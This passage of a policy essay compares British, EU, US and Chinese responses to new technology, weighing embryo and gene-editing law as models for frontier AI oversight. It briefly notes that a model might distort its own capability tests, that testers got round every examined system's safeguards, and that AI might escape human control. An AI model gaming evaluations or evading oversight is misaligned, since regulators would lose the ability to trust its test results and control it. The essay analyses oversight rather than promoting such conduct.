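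Medicines law has coped better. Delange (2026), in *UK to update regulatory definition of gene therapy medicines*, reports a plan to widen the definition to cover certain genome editing treatments and medicines made from synthetic genetic material. In November 2023, even under the old definition, Britain's medicines regulator became the first in the world to approve a CRISPR therapy, for two inherited blood disorders.

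In farming, the government used Brexit to loosen the rules. The EU's highest court had ruled in July 2018 that gene-edited crops fell under the strict law on genetically modified organisms. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 exempts plants and animals from those rules in England if their genetic changes could have arisen through traditional breeding. A wheat plant with one of its own genes switched off may qualify, but one carrying a fish gene would not.

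Ministers opened a consultation in January 2021 and introduced the bill in May 2022, and it received royal assent in March 2023. The detailed rules for plants came into force only in November 2025, and ministers left those for animals until later. Parliament took ten months of the nearly five years, a share similar to the one it took of the time spent on the Online Safety Act. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on a similar change in December 2025, which would apply about two years later. England was faster, but by less than supporters of Brexit might have hoped.

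The Act also strained devolution. The Scottish and Welsh governments objected to it and kept the older, stricter rules on growing such crops, and Northern Ireland still follows EU law on them. But the United Kingdom Internal Market Act 2020 generally allows goods that are legal to sell in England to be sold in Scotland and Wales, so English law may decide much of what Scottish consumers buy, even though the Scottish Parliament can still make its own policy. For example, a shop in Edinburgh could sell bread made from English gene-edited wheat that a nearby farmer could not plant without approval.

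### What an AI regulator could copy

Britain now oversees frontier AI roughly as it oversaw embryo research between 1985 and 1991, through experts who depend on voluntary co-operation. The AI Security Institute can test a model if the developer agrees, but it cannot stop a release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, argues that AI regulation needs independent institutions with adequate resources and statutory backing. The history of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) supports this. In 2010 ministers planned to abolish it and share out its work, but they could not do this on their own authority. They dropped the idea in 2013 after a consultation.

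An AI Act could copy the central mechanism of embryo regulation by making it an offence to offer in Britain, without a licence, any model above some level of capability. The number of cases would be manageable because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while the HFEA licenses more than a hundred clinics and laboratories. Parliament could write a few prohibitions into the Act and let the licensor set conditions for each model.

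An inquiry like Warnock's would be harder to conduct on AI. In 1984 embryologists broadly agreed about how an embryo develops, and the dispute was over how people ought to treat it. A committee can broker a compromise on a moral question like that. AI researchers disagree about facts, such as how likely a future system is to escape human control, and a compromise between their estimates could be far from the truth. Much of the evidence also comes from organisations with a stake in the answer, as Smajdor complained of embryo research. Unlike Warnock's, an AI inquiry would need its own technical staff and access to unreleased models.

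Clear prohibitions are also harder to write for AI. Fourteen days is easy to count and means the same thing in every laboratory. Training compute can be counted too, but developers can now get more capability from the same amount, so a limit on it would become outdated. A ban on specific capabilities, such as giving an amateur working instructions for a biological weapon, would date less quickly, but it would depend on tests whose results a developer or the model itself might distort. The history of the 14-day rule suggests setting such limits before anyone can reach them, when they don't yet restrict anyone's work. AI developers might approach a limit in one year, whereas embryologists took 26 years to approach theirs.

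More money cannot make embryos grow faster or shorten a nine-month pregnancy, so the HFEA could ask for a fourth scientific review of mitochondrial donation knowing that the technique would be much the same when the review finished. An AI licensor that took two years to assess a model would be judging a product its developer had already replaced. It would need permanent access to models during training, because an annual horizon scan would miss several generations of models.

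Embryo research and AI differ most in who bears the harm. If a clinic in Mexico treats a patient recklessly, the patient and child suffer, but people in Britain are no less safe. British embryo law therefore achieves most of its purpose even if other countries ignore it. A British AI licence could govern which models companies sell to British hospitals and banks, and most large developers would probably comply to keep their customers. But it could not protect those hospitals from attacks that use a foreign model whose weights anyone can download.

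The embryo system suits some domestic uses of AI much better. The few dozen police forces that use live facial recognition, for instance, all answer to British law, and an inspector can visit them. Parliament could ban certain uses and require a licence for the rest, issued by a regulator that has a lay chair and publishes figures on wrongful stops. No foreign government would need to agree, and a force could go on policing while it waited six months for a licence.

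## Expertise and continuity in government and Parliament

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has had specialists working on one subject since 1991, but ministers in charge of digital policy have rarely stayed long enough to see a law through. Nine secretaries of state held the job in the decade to July 2026, excluding one who covered a colleague's maternity leave. They averaged 13 months each, while the Online Safety Bill spent 19 months in Parliament alone. Six people have become prime minister since July 2016, compared with five in the previous 37 years.

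### Why ministers and officials keep moving

The political journalist Ian Dunt argues in *How Westminster Works … and Why It Doesn't* (2023) that Britain's failures come mostly from incentives and processes that would defeat even able, well-meaning people. Prime ministers appoint ministers to reward loyalty and balance factions, and nobody asks the candidates what they know about the work. Officials get a pay rise mainly through promotion, which usually means changing jobs or managing more people, so those who stay in one job and master a subject fall behind. MPs might catch the resulting mistakes, but party whips tell them how to vote and influence who becomes a minister, so an MP who studies a bill closely and then rebels will probably harm their career without changing the law.

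A committee under Lord Fulton made the same complaint in 1968. It reported that the civil service still rested on the philosophy of the "amateur", that officials moved too often between unrelated jobs, and that scientists and engineers seldom got the authority their skills deserved. The problem has lasted through six changes of governing party, so particular people are unlikely to be to blame, which supports Dunt's view.

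The Institute for Government's *Moving On* (Sasse and Norris, 2019) found that some departments lost between a fifth and a quarter of their staff each year, counting transfers to other departments. It estimated that turnover cost between £36 million and £74 million a year. Across the whole civil service, the institute calculated that 13.6% of staff left or changed department in 2021–22, the highest rate in at least a decade, though the rate has since fallen. That figure includes prison officers and job centre staff, who move less, and excludes people who change jobs within a department, so it probably understates how often a minister working on AI policy meets a new adviser.

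It is harder to show that ministers' ignorance produces bad technology law. Kenneth Clarke, who took the embryo bill to Parliament, was a barrister with no scientific training, but he had the Warnock report and years of public argument to draw on. Ministers without expertise can do well if they have knowledgeable advisers who stay in their posts. Prime ministers can also bring in experts by giving them peerages. Keir Starmer did this in 2024 with Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, who became science minister. Vallance left office two years later, in the week the new prime minister abolished his department.

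### The technology department, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak created DSIT, the technology department, in February 2023, and Andy Burnham abolished it on 21 July 2026, the day after taking office. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reports that most of it merged with the business department, while digital policy returned to the culture department, where it had been until 2023. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which co-ordinates the government's work. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that in the same week Burnham scrapped the digital identity scheme Starmer had been introducing.

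There is a reasonable case for the move. AI affects every ministry, so it makes sense to run AI policy from the centre. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now has a seat at the Cabinet table and has held the AI brief since September 2025, longer than many technology secretaries lasted.

But reorganisation takes officials' time away from policy. Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the change, cites the Institute for Government's estimate that a new or merged department costs about £15 million to set up, and far more in lost productivity. An earlier business department took two years to work normally. If this one takes as long, it will not work normally until mid-2028, after Britain's year leading the G20. Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reports that seven weeks after the announcement, ministers admitted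 that parts of the old department had still not been assigned to another department.

### Old computers and empty posts

The state also has trouble maintaining and protecting the technology it already owns. DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimated that 28% of central government's systems in 2024 were "legacy" systems, old ones that are expensive to maintain or that no supplier supports. The Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that 21 of the 72 riskiest legacy systems had no funding for repairs. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in January 2025 that independent assessors had examined 58 critical systems and found significant gaps in their defences.

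The UK government has too few digital specialists. In 2023 the National Audit Office counted 4% of civil servants as digital professionals, against an industry average of 8% to 12%. That year, one in three government cyber security posts was vacant or held by a temporary worker, and about half the digital and data posts that departments advertised in 2024 went unfilled. Low pay is the obvious reason. In 2023 the Treasury advertised for a head of cyber security at a salary of up to £57,500, well below what a bank would offer for similar work.

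Old systems can hide mistakes for decades. In 2021 the NAO reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had underpaid an estimated 134,000 pensioners by more than £1 billion, with some errors dating back to 1985. The errors happened partly because the rules were complicated and partly because staff had to check cases by hand across several computer systems. As with Horizon, the difficulty was in noticing the errors.

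### The AI Security Institute

Britain got round most of these obstacles when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Sunak announced an AI taskforce with £100 million in April 2023, appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it in June, and turned it into a permanent institute in November. The institute describes itself as a start-up inside government. It pays technical staff up to £145,000, has given more than £15 million in research grants, and has drawn leaders from the intelligence agency GCHQ and from AI companies. Its annual budget is about $80 million, judging by ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which puts the American equivalent's at $10 million.

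The money has bought expertise. In December 2025 the institute reported that its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every AI system they had examined. Few other governments could have found this out themselves.

Ministers could create the AI Security Institute without an Act, so it took months rather than the years needed for the fertility regulator. But the institute also lacks the legal protection that the regulator had in 2010, when ministers wanted to abolish the regulator. A prime minister who lost interest in AI safety could close the institute about as easily as Burnham closed DSIT.

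Events in September 2026 showed that the institute depends on developers' goodwill. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. Both companies released new models about two weeks later. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked them not to share these models with British testers until American officials had finished their own review. A senior American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

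A British licensing law could not easily make an American company defy the White House, and it would not cover a model that the company used only internally. But a legal right of access would at least remove the developer's discretion to refuse, which seems to have been the obstacle in the first case. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists what voluntary co-operation fails to guarantee: access before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The clause that ministers added to the cyber security bill in October may provide some of these guarantees.

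Specialists are also hard to keep. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, appeared before MPs in October as co-founder of a new organisation called Resolution. At the same hearing Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff in Downing Street. A month earlier the chair of the Commons science committee, in a letter published by UK Parliament, had raised concerns about a global lobbying job for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. A state is at a disadvantage when it trains its few experts and then has to deal with them as representatives of other organisations. But the moves need not be improper, and people who move in and out of government may leave both it and their other employers better informed.

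### The warning of 29 November 2026

On Sunday 29 November, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day, Burnham read out two passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister a few times a year. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of his part of the session in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

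In the first passage, the directors said they thought AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones with little or no human involvement. In the second passage, they said they believed, again with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems.

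Burnham told the committee that humans had to stay in control, and offered four principles to start international talks:

- control, so that AI does what people want and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- transparency, so that governments and the public know the risks and developers report incidents quickly
- independent verification of how developers manage risks, possibly by experts working inside the companies
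- AI for good, so that the public benefits and dangerous capabilities stay out of the wrong hands

The Prime Minister's Office said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and that the institute would publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. He hopes to turn these proposals into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. Over the weekend he had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their own research.

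The hearing took place days after a cyberattack on the DWP, the department that pays pensions and benefits, had forced the government to take some services offline. Nobody had yet established who was responsible. Burnham said that the attackers had used AI tools, while his office said more cautiously that the speed and nature of the attack suggested this. He added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The rise may partly reflect people looking harder, but it would be rash to assume that this explains all of it.

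Burnham ordered an investigation into the attack, a review of its lessons, and a rapid check of every department's defences. His office pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and promised a national cyber plan for 9 December. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not yet passed, would make essential services such as water and energy companies report serious attacks within 24 hours, extend cyber security rules to data centres and companies that run other firms' IT, and raise fines. A year after introducing the bill, and a week after an attack on the country's largest benefits system, the government had still not decided whether to apply these rules to its own services, though it offered an amendment committing it to review the question.

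The state did well on the narrow test of noticing a technological change. Specialists wrote on Sunday, and by Monday afternoon the prime minister had told Parliament and the letter was public. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute, so at least one useful body had survived two changes of prime minister.

Officials had already given much the same warning in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's account of why it set the institute up, where they wrote that the ability to build powerful systems "outpaces our ability to make them safe". In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle, then technology secretary, told both Houses that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. By November 2026 the evidence had become much stronger, especially on AI building AI. The legal position had barely changed in three years, and nothing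 Burnham announced that day obliged developers to do anything. The most practical advice on offer two days later was Narayan's suggestion that people open a second bank account, reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026).

### What Parliament can find out

Dunt makes an exception for select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that examine each department's work. He argues that MPs who prefer evidence to shouting tend to apply, and that the work then makes them more independent. Chairs can also outlast ministers. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, has chaired the business committee since 2023, apart from a gap around the 2024 election, and the business secretary has changed three times in that period. The latest change brought back Jonathan Reynolds and added science to the job, according to Jones (2026), in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as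 Burnham axes DSIT*.

Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published its invitations to the companies on 22 September 2026 in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). Three weeks later, on 13 October, it heard three panels in one afternoon. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists a first panel of researchers, including former employees of AI developers, followed by the four companies, and then the AI Security Institute and senior officials. Byrne said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

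The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, eight weeks after the invitations. It identified ten gaps in British law and policy, including no power to halt a dangerous deployment, no compulsory incident reporting and no protection for whistleblowers. It also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The committee had enough time to list the gaps but rather little to test ten remedies, though it plans more reports and has left the inquiry open to return to unanswered questions. Byrne told Burnham that the four principles echoed the report, but Burnham credited the AI Security Institute and his conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

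The committee has had less success obtaining documents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic removed parts of the report before publication. Byrne asked for the full text on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December, saying the missing passages could help competitors. White confirmed METR's main findings that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of this acceleration probably came from using AI. White also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

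Committees can formally demand papers and witnesses, but they have little power to punish anyone who refuses. The Commons last fined somebody in 1666. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, repeatedly declined to appear before MPs in 2018 and suffered only bad publicity. Anthropic answered within a week and has reason to stay on good terms with the British government, so Byrne may yet get the report. If he doesn't, MPs will have to rely on a version edited by the developer to judge one of the most important facts about AI development.

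Time and staff are also short. The same committee covers trade, employment rights, industrial strategy and consumer protection, and held 34 evidence sessions across all its subjects in the year to November 2025, according to WiredGov. MPs can turn to the House of Commons Library, which published Rough's (2026) briefing *AI safety* the day before the October hearing. They can also use the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, a small unit founded in 1989 that produces short, expert-reviewed summaries of research for both Houses, many of them written by doctoral students on three-month placements. That pace of work suits a subject like mitochondrial disease better than a faster-moving one like AI. Neither body can test AI models, so Parliament relies on an institute that answers to ministers to do this.

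### The case for existing procedure

In October 2026 Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the House of Lords' procedures were keeping up with AI and whether it would try out a regular slot for questions on the subject. Lord Ponsonby, who speaks for the committee in charge of procedure, replied that the committee had no plans for one (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said that peers could already ask topical, urgent and written questions, that ministers made regular statements, and that the committee would consider proposals for improvement.

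Events mostly support Ponsonby's view. Peers debated AI's risks on 8 January and superintelligent AI three weeks later (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about Anthropic's withheld model at Prime Minister's Questions in September. Two committees published substantial reports within ten weeks of each other, and the prime minister chose to announce a change of policy at a committee hearing. No procedural rule stopped anyone from raising AI. A special slot for AI would also set an awkward precedent, since peers who care about climate change or pandemics could fairly ask for one too.

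A regular slot would require ministers to answer questions on AI at set times. Most existing methods depend on news or on an interested member, so attention may fade in a quiet month even if a developer is training something dangerous. In the Commons, each main department answers questions about every five weeks, so closing DSIT removed a session devoted largely to technology. Questions on AI now compete for time with questions on everything else the Cabinet Office does. A monthly half-hour on AI would help make up for the lost session and take little parliamentary time.

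It would not deal with the harder problem. Ministers can answer only from what they know, and companies decide much of what ministers know. Parliament already has one model for handling secrets in its Intelligence and Security Committee, which reads classified material under a 2013 Act and publishes reports with the sensitive parts removed. That committee gets its papers from British agencies, which have to co-operate. An AI version would need a legal power over private companies, as well as a secure room. But such a committee would answer White's objection, because MPs could read the METR report without Anthropic's competitors seeing it.

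## How the EU, the United States and China have responded to AI

Since 2021, the European Union, the United States and China have each moved quickly with one legal instrument and slowly with another. The number of veto players in each system poorly explains this record. If it determined how fast a state responds to technology, China should be the fastest, with Britain not far behind and the EU and the United States much slower. Yet Britain, which has few veto players, still has no AI bill.

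### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It then needed a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, just over 39 months after the proposal.

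The EU's AI Act sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, education and policing. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI and dealt only with systems designed for specific purposes. A model that can screen job applicants, mark essays and write software doesn't fit that scheme.

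EU governments were drafting text on general-purpose AI for the AI Act by late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, but the hardest bargaining came at the end of the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law, and these three represented nearly half, so they needed only one ally. The final compromise put documentation duties on most general-purpose models and stricter safety duties on the most powerful. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts among the most powerful.

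The slow process produced a better law in this respect, because if the EU had passed the Commission's text within a year, the Act would have had no rules written for models like those behind ChatGPT. The duties on general-purpose models, which were added late, have applied since August 2025, while the duties on high-risk systems, the original core of the Act, still do not apply.

The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that this date worried businesses because the standards and technical guidelines they needed were not ready. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and it became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone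 systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Even without further delay, the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

The institutions took 39 months to pass the Act but only eight to delay it. The veto-player model explains the difference well, since nearly everyone preferred a delay to duties that companies did not know how to meet. According to Heuking (2026), the same amending law banned two more practices, so the quick process could tighten the Act as well as loosen it.

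The Act also lets the Commission make some changes faster, through delegated acts that take effect unless the Parliament or the national governments object. The Commission can use them to change the computing threshold or to add uses to the high-risk list within the existing fields. Verfassungsblog notes that the Parliament had wanted the Commission to be able to add whole new fields, and warns that such powers can somewhat reduce democratic legitimacy. The procedure resembles Britain's negative procedure for statutory instruments, but the Commission, unlike most British ministers, has no majority of its own in a body that can object.

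In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It helped that the EU already had duties in force. The newsletter techieray reports that the European Commission relied on the cybersecurity obligations of general-purpose model providers, while the Bank of England, the Treasury and Britain's financial conduct regulator issued a joint statement.

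### What European experts expected

In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel of experts over several rounds, normally without telling them who else is taking part. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports one on the future of European AI policy. In its first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation.

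That percentage represents about 18 people. The researchers invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first round and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Only two of the first 22 worked in industry, and people who already worried about gaps in regulation may have been more willing to reply. The experts answered in April and May 2024, before the Act was in force. The question was about governments in general, so the result doesn't show that experts expect democracies to do worse than other states. One respondent blamed slow democratic decisions on the need to consult every group in society, but another called the idea that regulation lags "an old argument and not universally true".

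The panel's views on remedies are more useful than its forecast. In the second round, 84% of 18 respondents said that giving regulators enough resources was important for keeping the Act up to date, the highest share for any of the six measures listed. Regulatory sandboxes, on which Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab depends, scored lowest. Events have since supported the emphasis on implementation, because by 2024 the EU had a law on high-risk systems but not the technical guidance to apply it.

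### An active president and a slow Congress

In the United States, a federal bill needs a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then the president's signature. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Congress can pass narrow measures, such as the May 2025 law that made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, but it has passed no general law on frontier AI. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at one.

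States have filled some of the gap. A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after the bill was introduced, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI. President Trump then tried to limit state regulation by executive order. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* says the Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws that the administration might challenge.

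The president moved faster on frontier models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in the draft. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The callers had no constitutional power to block the order, but they appear to have delayed it by 12 days.

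The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, the department cited national security and asked the company to bar foreign nationals from using them. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the demand was backed by criminal penalties. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

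OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June to a small group of partners after the government asked it to limit the launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's view that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a general launch in early July.

Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article from October. After June, developers knew what the Commerce Department might do if they ignored a "voluntary" request. The framework was still secret, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. That uncertainty matters to Britain's AI Security Institute because the White House asked developers that autumn to make the institute wait.

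Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that a president with this power could let one party's national committee use a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration, which was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, wanted to hurt the company. Without published criteria, nobody outside government can properly test that suspicion.

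In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from public consultation and ordinary judicial review. A company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution, and might sometimes succeed. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections anyway. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate models whose weights are public.

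The codified constitution has made it hard for Congress to write rules for AI, but it has not stopped the president from making demands case by case under a statute that Congress passed before frontier models existed. Conner wants Congress to give the president an explicit, temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. This would preserve most of the speed with which the president can now act. But the same Congress would have to pass the law, and Trump could veto it.

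### China's quick rules and missing law

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It took comments for a month, and the final version came into force on 15 August, four months after the draft. The regulator could build on earlier rules for recommendation algorithms (2021) and AI-generated media (2022). The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American research institute, finds that controlling information was a central goal of these rules.

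Chinese officials moved quickly but still consulted others. A later Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) traces how academics, journalists, mid-level officials and company researchers shaped the country's AI rules through public argument and technical workshops. Comments on the generative AI draft visibly changed the final rules. The April draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final rules required providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted systems not offered to the public in China.

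Participants in the consultation could not question the political purpose of the rules. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots generally refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. A company can sue over a particular penalty, but Chinese courts cannot strike down the rules.

The Chinese government can reverse a mistake quickly when the damage is obvious. In December 2023 a regulator proposed limits on spending in online games, and the two largest games companies lost about $80 billion in market value in a day. The draft disappeared from the regulator's website within about a month. Officials could see the damage immediately in share prices. They see the harm done by censorship much less clearly, because censorship also hides the complaints of the people it harms.

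China has been slower to pass primary legislation on AI. Its national legislature put AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* says no official draft of a comprehensive law has appeared. South Korea, a democracy with a codified constitution, brought a general AI law into force in January 2026.

On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed its latest measure, export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, lists 14 of them as prohibited and 26 as restricted. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Chan reports that it could also restrict exports of models with at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or certain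 world-leading capabilities.

Exporters had to register some transfers from the day the draft appeared, although public comments stayed open until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). By 22 October, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). AsiaOne also cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed possible limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. Large companies therefore had months to object in private, while smaller exporters may have learned of the registration duty on the day it began.

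### Comparing the four systems

The table includes Britain's Online Safety Act because Britain has no general AI law to compare. The time for each measure runs from its formal proposal or a bill's introduction and excludes earlier preparation.

| Instrument | Time from proposal to effect | Who could block it | How people can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 39 months to entry into force, at least 79 to high-risk duties | The European Parliament, or at least four governments with over 35% of the population | EU courts can annul it |
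| EU postponement of high-risk duties | 8 months | The European Parliament, or at least four governments with over 35% of the population | EU courts can annul it |
| US export controls on Anthropic's models | Immediate, with no public proposal | Nobody outside the executive in advance | Mainly constitutional claims in court |
| Chinese generative AI rules | 4 months | Party leaders or one of the agencies issuing the rules | Lawsuits over individual penalties |
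| Chinese draft export controls | Same day for registration, longer for the full list | Party leaders or one of the two ministries | Public comments, and lawsuits over individual decisions |
| UK Online Safety Act | 40 months to child safety duties | A Commons majority, while the Lords could delay it | Courts can review Ofcom's decisions but cannot strike down the Act |

The speed of response varies as much within each system as between systems. The Commerce Department acted in a day and Congress failed to pass a general law under the same US Constitution, so the Constitution alone cannot explain the difference. The type of legal instrument matters more. Executives can act in days or months under existing powers, while broad new legislation takes years in the EU and the UK, and neither the United States nor China has passed any. A fair comparison would match Chinese regulations with British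 statutory instruments, and the EU's AI Act with the general AI law that China has not written.

These cases show that democracies can act quickly on AI and that having few veto players does not guarantee speed. California's elected legislature acted quickly, and its law is a better example than Trump's use of export controls because legislators debated and voted on it. Britain and China have few veto players, but neither has a general AI law yet.

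Four cases are not enough to measure how much democracy slows a government down. China is the only autocracy among the four, and it differs from the others in many ways besides its lack of elections. The measures also had different aims. China's 2023 rules extended an existing system for controlling what people read, which is simpler than agreeing on safety duties for hiring software across 27 countries. The date a rule takes effect also does not show whether it works, and the EU's high-risk duties have not yet been tested.

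How quickly a government can respond to AI also depends on where the developers are based. In 2026 the United States and China both turned to export controls, despite having very different constitutions, because export law gives officials wide discretion and the companies were within their jurisdiction. British ministers have similar powers under the Export Control Act 2002, which they could use on a model built in London but not to make Anthropic withdraw one in California.

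## How weak government could impair the response to advanced AI

Some people think the quality of British government affects how advanced AI turns out, even if British ministers cannot make a Californian company withdraw a model. They argue that a badly run state receives warnings late, employs too few people who understand them, has lost its citizens' trust and turns to another subject within months. As a result, they say, its ministers miss decisions about dangerous AI systems or make them badly, which makes a disaster more likely. Evidence from other emergencies supports the earlier claims, but the later ones depend mostly on forecasts about AI.

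### Bad government as a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord gave this kind of argument its vocabulary in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about existential risks, which threaten to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Ord calls something a risk factor if it raises the chance of such a catastrophe without being one itself, much as lack of exercise raises the chance of a heart attack. He measures its size with a subtraction:

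size of a risk factor = (total risk with the factor as it is now) − (total risk with the factor at its best possible level)

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He put existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that a tenth of this would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. War between them therefore accounts for about 1.7 percentage points of risk, far more than the 0.1% he assigned to nuclear war directly, because hostile powers may also race to build other weapons and take more chances with them.

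These figures are educated guesses, and nobody seems to have made even a guess like this for the quality of British government. The subtraction is still useful, because anyone making the argument has to say what a better government would do differently. A bad British government does not add to a danger that an ideal one could do nothing about.

### Evidence from earlier emergencies

The best British evidence on late decisions comes from Covid-19. In November 2025 the public inquiry concluded that the government had done too little, too late, and called February 2020 a lost month. It cited a modelling estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, nearly half the total. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but infections were doubling every few days, so a week's delay allowed roughly two more doublings.

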